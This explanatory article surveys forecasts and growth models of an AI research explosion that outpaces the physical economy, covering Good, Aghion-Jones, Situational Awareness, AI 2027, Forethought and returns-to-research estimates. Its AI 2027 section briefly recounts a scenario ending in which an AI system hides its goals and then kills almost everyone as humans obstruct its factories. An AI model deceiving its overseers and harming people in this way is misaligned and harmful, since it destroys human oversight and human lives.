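# Scenarios where AI capability explodes inside AI research while the wider economy lags

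## What it means for AI to explode inside research while the economy lags

AI companies are trying to automate their own research, so that AI systems do most of the work of building the next AI systems. If they succeed, AI could improve very quickly and surpass human researchers. The effect on the rest of the economy is much less clear. Wheat would still take a season to grow, hospitals would still take years to build, and researchers would still have to wait for patients' results in drug trials. So AI could conceivably become better at research than every human while most people's food, housing, health care and energy stay much as they were.

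Forecasters call the period in which AI rapidly surpasses human ability a "takeoff". In a *lopsided takeoff*, AI capability and the fields it affects directly advance far faster than the production of ordinary goods and services. These are fields where most of the work is thinking and computing, such as mathematics and software. Economists and forecasters disagree mainly about how long such a period could last.

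### Research, technology and output

Someone who predicts an AI explosion may mean that AI research speeds up, that technology in general speeds up, or that the economy produces far more physical goods and services. People often treat these claims as one, but each needs different evidence. In a lopsided takeoff, AI research speeds up but the production of physical goods and services doesn't.

In an *intelligence explosion*, AI doing AI research speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the software-driven kind, which comes from better algorithms, data and code alone. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips depend on years of manufacturing and construction. The paper also gives reasons why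 companies may automate AI research before most other work, hardly any of which apply to roofing or nursing: the research is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, the competitive reward is large, and the companies have unmatched data on their own workflows.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that technology in general would then speed up too, and gives better than even odds of a century of technological progress within a decade. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to advance fastest, while fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would gain less. They point out that the overall pace is an average, so the world could make a century of progress in a decade even if medicine made none. Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They allow that even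 AI far above human level in every field might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialized materials and regulatory compliance all take time.

Inventions don't raise material output until they are produced in quantity. Forethought expects this to happen through an *industrial explosion*, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. But people would have to help build the first capable robots, so even on this account the expansion would start fairly gradually. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economics, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. If they're right, automating research, which AI companies are best placed to achieve first, has a less certain effect on output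 than automating production.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote a version of the bold reply that robotics may take longer and society may slow the rollout in medicine or law, but automated AI researchers would go on to solve whatever still stood in the way of automating everything. On this view, the three claims are separated only by time. The argument doesn't show that the gap would be short, because more thinking may do little to shorten some obstacles, such as construction schedules.

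### What economists count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Is GDP, and Why Is It Important?* (2019). "Final" means that a loaf of bread counts, but the flour in it isn't counted again. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. *GDP Education* (2020), a leaflet from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US figure, defines GDP as the sum of consumer spending, investment, government spending, and net exports (exports minus imports).

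GDP is an imperfect measure of a lopsided takeoff. New data centers count as investment, so an AI building boom can raise GDP without improving people's diets or lowering their rent. GDP also counts goods at their prices, so an excellent AI tutor that is almost free adds almost nothing. The output of food, housing, medicine and energy shows more directly whether the wider economy is lagging, and GDP is a rough summary of that output.

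Splitting growth into its sources helps show how AI research might raise output. Labor productivity is real output per hour of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) approximates its growth as the sum of three contributions: more capital per hour worked, a more skilled workforce, and a remainder called *total factor productivity* (TFP). If a bakery owner buys a second oven for the same two bakers and they bake more bread per hour, the gain comes from *capital deepening*, which means more machines, buildings and equipment per worker. If the bakers instead get more loaves from the same ovens, flour and hours, TFP has risen.

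Statisticians infer total factor productivity (TFP) by dividing an index of output by an index of combined inputs. According to BLS's *Technical note*, the result reflects technological change along with returns to scale and other factors that the inputs miss. BLS estimates that in the US business cycle of 2000–07, output grew 2.8% a year and combined inputs grew 1.5%, so TFP grew about 1.3%. In the next cycle, 2007–19, TFP grew 0.6% a year.

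Research raises output mainly through total factor productivity (TFP), by finding ways to produce more with the same labor and capital. But many of these improvements require new equipment, so the gains arrive only as fast as firms can buy and install it. A software improvement can reach millions of users in a day, but a utility has to raise money, get permits and build a plant before anyone benefits from an improved power plant design. A research explosion could therefore produce an enormous stock of good designs well before it produces much capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker.

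### Left shoes and right shoes

Left and right shoes are perfect *complements* because each is useless without the other, so the scarcer one limits the number of pairs. If a factory could make left shoes for free but the supply of right shoes stayed at ten, the world would still have only ten pairs. Left shoes from two different factories are *substitutes*. If one factory's shoes become much cheaper, buyers can switch to them and lose little.

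Most pairs of goods or tasks lie between these extremes. The *elasticity of substitution* (σ) measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is 0.5 and one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms use about 5% more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, this response is too weak to offset the fall in price, so the cheaper input's share of spending shrinks. The scarce input takes up a growing share and limits total output. When σ is above 1, spending shifts toward the cheaper input, and shortages of other inputs matter less and less.

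The effect of a lopsided takeoff on growth depends largely on whether cheap intelligence needs other inputs to be useful or can replace them. Coey (2025) models an economy that makes only houses and code, in which only code improves quickly. If people want the two in fixed proportions, housing gradually absorbs all the labor and growth stalls. Growth can also stall when the goods are somewhat substitutable, but Coey stresses that this isn't guaranteed. With other preferences, labor moves to code or settles between the two sectors. How strongly the goods complement each other is an empirical question that verbal argument can't settle.

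### From Good's machine to an economy with slow parts

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its classic form, and he made the three claims together from the start. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine good enough to design a better machine. He predicted that an "explosion" would follow, that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that "it will no longer be necessary for people to work." He moved from AI research to technology in general to the end of labor in a couple of sentences.

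The better-known version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Good drafted in 1963 and amended in 1964. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind." An earlier writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good half-jokingly suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. His estimate covers the worth of the machine's thinking but leaves out how the world would turn that thinking into goods.

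Economists took up that omission half a century later. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divide all tasks into cognitive and physical ones and let AI improve itself at the cognitive tasks according to

$$\dot{A}_{\text{cognitive}} = A_{\text{cognitive}}^{1+\phi}$$

Here $A_{\text{cognitive}}$ is the level of machine intelligence and the dot marks its rate of change. If φ is greater than zero, the growth rate rises as intelligence increases, and intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. This is a mathematical version of Good's intelligence explosion. They add that the direct effect on economic output may be modest if production requires physical tasks, which they think hardly anyone would dispute.

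A small calculation with their production function shows how modest. They write output as

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 (a_i x_i)^{\rho}\, di\right)^{1/\rho}, \quad \rho < 0$$

where $x_i$ is the labor or capital that goes into task $i$ and $a_i$ is productivity at that task. A negative ρ means that σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ), is below 1. Set ρ at −1, so that σ is one half, and start with every task equally productive. Now make productivity infinite in half of all tasks. Output doubles. If every worker and machine freed from those tasks moves over to the other half, it doubles once more, to four times the starting level. After that, more intelligence adds nothing, and growth depends entirely on the tasks that haven't improved. A fourfold rise in output would be an enormous event, but it is a one-time rise and a long way from infinity.

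Aghion and colleagues cite computing as a cautionary precedent. Machine calculation became about a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, but economic growth did not accelerate. Over the same period, power plants made only modest gains in efficiency, which is limited by the laws of thermodynamics. Charles Jones, one of the three, makes a similar point in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). He notes that people are not 100 million times more productive than in the 1970s, even though a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to then.

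The precedent is suggestive but not decisive, because computers sped up arithmetic, a narrow part of work, whereas AI that matches the best human researchers could speed up a growing range of tasks. In the 2019 chapter's second equation, machine intelligence also drives the growth of productivity at *physical* tasks, and output then explodes along with intelligence. A footnote gives the alternative, a fixed physical ceiling that no amount of intelligence can raise. The chapter therefore shows that one exploding sector need not make the whole economy explode. Whether it would depends on how well intelligence turns into physical productivity, and the equations assume an answer rather than derive one. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, with slow tasks acting as a drag.

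The same reasoning applies to AI research itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats it as a bundle of tasks, some of which only humans can do. If that human share shrinks too slowly, it ends up limiting the pace of research, however productive the automated share becomes. Slow tasks could therefore make the research explosion smaller as well as delay its effect on the wider economy.

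### Levels and growth rates

Growth rates are easy to misjudge because they compound. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first estimating how much richer people will be by some date, then calculating the annual rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7% a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows 16.6% a year. US growth has averaged roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

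| Annual growth | Size after 15 years (today = 1) | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 51 | about 2,600 |

Forecasts from people close to AI development are near the bottom of this table. Moll and Imas cite forecasts of 10–15% annual growth from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Moll and Imas think the explosion in AI capability has already begun, and they point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. Their position is close to a forecast of a lopsided takeoff, though 4–5% would be more than double the historical rate.

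The longer an economy grows slowly, the faster it must grow afterward to double within 15 years. If it grows 2% a year for the first five years, it must grow 6.1% a year for the remaining ten. If it grows 2% a year for the first ten, it must grow 10.4% a year for the last five.

### The size of the explosion and the length of the lag

How lopsided a takeoff would be depends on two quantities. The first is the size of the research explosion, meaning how much faster AI improves and for how long. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. This assumes that the returns to research effort stay near their estimated historical values and that nothing else slows progress.

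The other is *the lag*, the time between AI matching the best human AI researchers and a large rise in the output of physical goods and services. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued in 2020 that such a gap could last years. He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had proposed defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in a single year. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo objected that growth is an effect of AI capability and so has to come later, after companies have designed and tested products, built factories and got past established competitors. A long lag could still end abruptly. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, world growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%, because far stronger technology exists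 by the time the earlier inventions reach wide use.

The two quantities also interact. If AI research runs at ten times today's pace, a five-year lag contains fifty years of AI progress at today's pace, and some of that progress would go into robots, factory design and whatever else was holding output back. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple simulation in which full automation of software research, plus 5% automation in other sectors, sends output to infinity within six years. A companion column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, says the calculation leaves out the drag from tasks only humans can do. Moll and Imas put that drag near the center of their argument and expect no double-digit growth for at least a decade. These numbers differ partly because the two sides count different things as a large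 rise. Most economists would already consider an economy growing 5% a year transformed, while someone expecting output to double every year would think the lag had hardly begun to end.

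## Written scenarios of a takeoff that starts in AI research

Some forecasters have written scenarios that give a date for each stage of the lag. In the two best-known, published in 2024 and 2025, AI systems take over AI research first, and robots and factories catch up a few years later. Forethought has studied the same sequence more analytically, by estimating how fast progress in each stage could speed up further progress.

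### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. More computing power and better algorithms had taken AI from roughly a preschooler's ability to a bright high-school student's in four years, and Aschenbrenner thought another jump of that size could produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. A company could then run the equivalent of about 100 million researchers and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would follow by the end of the decade.

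Factories change later in this account. AI systems direct human workers at first, and robots eventually take over the physical work too. In his growth forecast, Aschenbrenner allowed for the possibility that regulations might require human doctors and lawyers and that people might resist the spread of robot factories. Both would hold down GDP growth, but production could still explode wherever governments removed the barriers. The essays give no single year for this, but the order of events puts it around 2030 or soon after.

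### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story almost month by month. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds its models to be especially good at AI research. The story measures research speed with a multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means that the company makes ten months of algorithmic progress in one month. This speeds up AI progress as a whole only about fivefold, because about half of that progress comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate.

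| Date in the story | Research multiplier | The public economy |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Some workers automate routine parts of their jobs |
| Late 2026 | about 2 | Stocks rise 30% over the year; junior programmers struggle to find work |
| March 2027 | 4 | OpenBrain keeps its best models private |
| June–July 2027 | 10 | A cheap model goes on sale; new apps multiply; hiring of programmers nearly stops |
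| September 2027 | 50 | The public still lacks access to the best models |
| Mid-2028 | (superintelligence) | Many people lose their jobs; GDP soars; new medicines arrive weekly but wait for approval |
| End of 2028 | | Factories make a million robots a month |
| Late 2029 | | Poverty has ended and most diseases have cures |

The multiplier rises much more slowly than the amount of AI labor. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithmic progress only quadruples, because coding is just one part of research. By September it runs 300,000 copies of a model that is better than any human at AI research and thinks about 50 times as fast. The multiplier is still only 50, because the company has too few chips to run all the experiments those copies could design. The scenario therefore already includes much of the slowdown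 that skeptics point to, at least inside the laboratory.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, separates two kinds of obstacle in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Some, such as a shortage of computing power, slow AI progress. Others, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory, slow the automation of the economy. If both are severe, AI and the economy improve together over a long period. A lopsided takeoff requires weak obstacles to AI progress and strong obstacles to automating the economy. In *AI 2027*, the economic obstacles are fairly weak too, so the lag is short.

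OpenBrain causes part of that lag by holding back its most capable models to concentrate on research. It releases its superintelligent model to the public only in mid-2028. An earlier release would have changed office work sooner, but it would have had less effect on factories.

In *AI 2027*, physical production picks up in 2028. The American and Chinese governments, competing in an arms race, open special economic zones with waived regulations. Workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the high pay, and AI systems direct them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make consumer goods and weapons, but most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. The scenario gives the zones a doubling time of about a year if they had to supply themselves, and a shorter one because they can trade with everyone else.

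One reference point for that number is a modern car factory, which produces roughly its own weight in cars in under a year. The comparison is loose because the factory makes cars rather than another factory, and it buys steel, glass and electronics from suppliers that would also have to double. The authors add that plants and insects often double in weeks, so they think the doubling time could eventually fall far below a year.

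A million robots a month would also add little to a world workforce of more than 3.5 billion people. Even if every robot worked around the clock and did the work of four people, a year's production of 12 million would add the equivalent of a little over 1%. GDP soars in the story's mid-2028, before even that many robots exist, so the growth would have to come mostly from software, services and investment. A large rise in the output of ordinary goods is more plausible in the story's 2029 than in its 2028.

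The scenario has two endings. In one, people slow down and keep control. In the other, material abundance lasts about a year, until an AI system that has been hiding its goals kills almost everyone in mid-2030 because humans have become an obstacle to its expanding factories.

### The November 2026 update

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Its main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest in the group, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a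 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The largest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR, which tests AI models, guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the probability of this was below 4%.

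Their new dates come from several methods. Simple extrapolations of recent trends put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median moved to February 2027. They couldn't reach strong conclusions about why the model had been so wrong. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true acceleration as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and at 1.3 the lead over the scenario would disappear. The direction of the update seems sound, but the model missed by too much in three months to support dates accurate to the month.

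The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction but worries that some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The update changes only when the lag starts. Its milestones cover research and office work, and it gives no new date for a surge in factory output. If that surge came when people had previously expected, an earlier research explosion would make the lag longer. The lag would stay the same or shrink only if the extra AI progress also brought robots and factories sooner.

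### Software, chip design and chip production

Both stories assume that better software can carry AI most of the way to superintelligence. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) leaves this open and discusses how much of the chip industry AI would also have to take over. Its companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), gives rough odds that each type of explosion would accelerate, meaning that each advance in capability would take less time than the last.

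| Type of explosion | What AI has to improve | Odds of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and code | about 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip design | about 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, chip design and chip production | about 90% |

The odds rise down the table because each type includes the feedback loops of the types above it, and because the added loops are stronger. Doubling the number of robots can double the number they build, and if they also improve robot technology at all, output more than doubles. Software research isn't guaranteed to accelerate this way, because good ideas may become harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them. All these figures ignore regulation and other human obstacles, so Davidson and colleagues say the true chances are lower.

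A higher chance of acceleration doesn't mean a faster start, because chips improve more slowly than software. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle limits how explosive the loop can be.

The three types would affect people outside the AI industry very differently. A software explosion needs no new factories, so it could happen while the physical economy hardly changes. A full-stack explosion needs robots that can build chip plants, and such robots could presumably build much else. AI might then improve more slowly, but the takeoff would be far less lopsided. On Forethought's numbers, the chance of a software explosion, the most lopsided type, is about even before accounting for human obstacles.

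### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The industrial explosion* (2025) takes up the story once AI can do all cognitive work. It describes three stages of physical production:

1. AI systems direct human workers, and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers, and robot factories make copies of themselves about once a year, using roughly today's physical technology.
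3. Extremely small machines build things atom by atom or nearly so, and eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

The lag depends mostly on the opening stage, because if ordinary goods became abundant in the early years, it would happen then. The estimate for this stage is also the hardest to check, because nobody has seen how much a factory's output rises when a superhuman manager directs every worker. A tenfold rise in five years would mean growth of 58% a year, more than ten times what Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline. Better direction would cut waste and mistakes, but it wouldn't make concrete set faster or provide a machine that a plant lacks.

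In the robot stage, the paper forecasts that the number of robots will double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Where the figure falls in that range greatly affects how fast the number of robots grows. Suppose the world starts with one million capable robots and they initially double every year. Twelve doublings would give about four billion, roughly one for every worker alive. That would take twelve years at a constant pace, eight years if the growth rate doubled after every five doublings, and about two years if it doubled after every doubling.

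One reader of the paper thought superintelligent designers would learn more from each round of production than human engineers do, so the growth rate would rise sooner. Another thought the paper might be far too optimistic about the shortest possible doubling time of a solar-powered factory. Such a factory has to collect enough energy to build its successor, including the panels, and intelligence can't increase the strength of sunlight. Better panels or other sources of power would help, so the energy requirement would limit growth more in the late stages than in the early ones.

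Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If that trend continued, production would reach a million a month around spring 2030, little more than a year later than in *AI 2027*. Epoch AI warns that the humanoid trend starts from a tiny and unusual base, and it trusts the trend for four-legged robots more. Output of those was 81,000 and doubling every ten months, which would bring it to a million a month in mid-2031.

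Robotic arms, an established industrial product, are a more sobering comparison. Companies made 570,000 of them in 2025, and output doubles only every eight years. But manufacturers already make 33 million wheeled robots a year, which is well over a million a month. "A million robots a month" therefore means little without knowing what the robots can do.

Wartime production gives some evidence of how much faster output can grow when demand is urgent. Epoch AI finds that growth rates rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, which include mobilization for the Second World War and drone production after the war in Ukraine began. With the same speedup, annual output of established types of robot would double every 10 to 16 months, close to Forethought's figure of one year. These figures are based on production run by human engineers and managers, so superhuman ones might do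 better. But they are for growth in annual output when the wider economy supplies the parts, not for a robot factory that has to copy its mines, power plants and suppliers as well as itself.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The arithmetic is right, since the robot would have to replace 1,000 hours of work, which is about six weeks of continuous operation. But the calculation assumes that the robot can already do a person's whole job, and the $30,000 price would only be possible if robots were produced in volumes like those of cars. A six-week payback would make almost any company want robots, but companies would still have to wait for someone to build the factories.

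### The dates compared

| Forecast | AI research automated | Material output surges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 2027–28 | Around 2030 or soon after (inferred) | Roughly 2–4 years |
| *AI 2027* | 2027 | 2028–29 | 1–2 years |
| Lifland and colleagues | Probably 2027 | No date given | Open |
| *The industrial explosion* | No date; starts from full cognitive automation | Within a few years of that | A few years |

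All of the gaps are shorter than a decade. This is only weak evidence that the lag would be short, because the forecasts share many assumptions and some authors. *AI 2027*, for instance, cites Forethought's account of the industrial explosion and basically agrees with it.

The dates in *AI 2027* for AI itself have had a mixed record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%.

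The average hid large differences. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the February figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction. The group itself estimated that the research speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A reply there from the scenario's side noted that AI companies' revenue, which was 80% of the prediction in the February scoring, had since passed it. Nine months after that scoring, the group judged the research speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this change is real progress, and some probably comes from measuring the speed-up differently.

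Kokotajlo's expectations have also moved back and forth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median date for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing, but they kept 2027 because it was still the single most likely year. His median for the automation of coding, an earlier milestone, was late 2029 before it moved to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November 2026 he again expected the automation of all AI research in 2027.

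Other forecasters did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that expert forecasters, the public and AI researchers had all expected slower progress than occurred. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. This is a good reason to take the scenarios' research dates seriously, but it is little evidence for their factory dates, which haven't arrived yet.

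The record of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, hints that social and economic effects are harder to forecast. The scenario correctly predicted $100 million training runs, export controls on AI chips and models that reason step by step, but it also expected AI propaganda to become a powerful force. Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn’t been as effective as feared".

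### What a story can establish

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is internally consistent. Writing *AI 2027* meant deciding how many copies of a model would run, who would have access to it and where the factory workers would come from, which would have exposed any contradiction among those answers. Readers can also identify the exact step they doubt. Someone who accepts everything up to September 2027 but doubts that robots could double in a year would expect a lopsided takeoff that lasts much longer.

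A coherent scenario can still be improbable. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the whole story has only an 11% chance. Real steps depend on one another, so the true figure could be higher, but each added detail still makes a story less likely even as it makes it more vivid. *AI 2027* acknowledges that the advance from competent research engineer to superintelligence, which takes a year in the story, could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

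A scenario with nearly the opposite outcome can be just as coherent. In "Plateau", from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI models keep improving for a while, but every serious use needs customization, security reviews and staff training. Adoption is slow, the promised economic transformation doesn't happen, and investors stop paying for ever-larger training facilities. Each step is familiar from earlier technologies. AI companies' rising revenue has so far been evidence against the prediction that investors will be disappointed, but slow adoption in hospitals, construction firms and utilities is still entirely possible.

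## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

Every scenario of explosive progress in AI research relies on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. Such loops are common in technology. Engineers use computers to design faster computers, yet keeping chip progress at the same pace has required ever more engineers. Economists have therefore tried to work out how strong the loop in AI research must be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They use equations from the theory of economic growth, and the answer depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

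### One turn of the loop

Chan and colleagues describe the loop in two steps. First, a company expands its workforce by running many copies of an AI system that can do research. That workforce then finds better algorithms, which make the next AI system more capable or cheaper to run, so the same chips support a larger and better workforce.

AI could supply a very large research workforce from the start. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In one test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that expert-level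 AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

Progress wouldn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and a larger workforce duplicates more work. They also need chips to test their ideas. Training requires data, and the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028, although models can generate their own training data in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more regardless of how many researchers there are.

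### Returns to research effort

Most of the models focus on how quickly ideas get harder to find. They represent this with the *returns to research effort* (r), the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort doubles. What happens next depends on r:

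- If r is above 1, that extra effort more than pays for the next doubling of efficiency, so each doubling comes sooner than the last.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. AI keeps improving, but ever more slowly.

In symbols, Chan and colleagues write

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $A$ is the quality of the software and $E$ is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. With research fully automated, $E$ is proportional to $A$, so the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. It rises over time if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r, defined as λ/β, is above 1.

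Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the growth of research effort. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval, for language models, lies entirely above 1. Other researchers have estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess.

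These figures may also be off. Ho and Whitfill approximated research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses useful work in neighboring fields. Their data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the best algorithms, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more at large scale than at small. Some gains counted as software progress may therefore have needed more chips, in which case r would be lower in an explosion with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, which would make the true r higher.

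### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues get their tenfold speed-up by averaging the estimates across the three areas, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. At today's pace, better software halves the computing needed to train a model of given ability about every 4.5 months. From that starting point, progress would be ten times as fast after 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

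Software efficiency has to double about 8.5 times over the 17 months, which would take a little over three years at today's pace. The speed-up builds gradually, so most of this progress would come near the end.

The result is very sensitive to r. The table applies the same method with β fixed at 1.

| r | Time until progress is ten times faster | Efficiency gain needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 years | 10 billion-fold |
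| 1.2 | 2.6 years | 100,000-fold |
| 1.4 | 1.4 years | about 300-fold |
| 1.9 | 9 months | 13-fold |

At the low end of Ho and Whitfill's range, a tenfold speed-up would require software to become 100,000 times more efficient on the same chips, which may not be possible. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

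The estimate of λ is also odd because growth models usually cap λ at 1, on the reasoning that twice as many people working at once shouldn't make more than twice as many discoveries. If λ were 1 and r were unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. The larger assumptions are that AI does all the research from the first day and that no shortage of chips, data or training time slows progress. Economists have tested these equations mainly on technologies that improved by a few percent a year, so applying them to millions of AI researchers is a large extrapolation.

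### The time each cycle takes

By the end of those 17 months, software efficiency would be doubling every two weeks, while a single large training run now takes about three months. Companies could partly get around this by continuing to improve the same model after its main training and by using more efficient training to shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach could go.

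This problem doesn't appear in the equation because, in it, every improvement contributes to further research instantly. Ord instead models progress as a series of separate cycles, each of which takes time. If cycles can't get shorter than some minimum, progress can still accelerate enormously, but it can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each cycle adds.

Cycle times vary widely. Redesigning the software that surrounds a model may take seconds, improving its main training takes months, and replacing the current generation of chip-printing machines would take decades. Ord expects the fastest cycles to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the model changes. He finds it plausible that growth starts at today's human pace, accelerates as AI takes over the work, settles at a much faster but steady rate once the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.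 Such an explosion could still fit years of progress into months, so the minimum cycle time affects how the explosion ends more than whether it happens.

### Whether researchers can make up for scarce chips

Automated AI researchers need chips both to run and to test their ideas. If the supply of chips for testing limits progress, adding millions of researchers would mostly lengthen the wait to run experiments. This is partly why Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who expect broad automation to matter more than automated research, doubt a software-only explosion. Supporters of the idea reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones.

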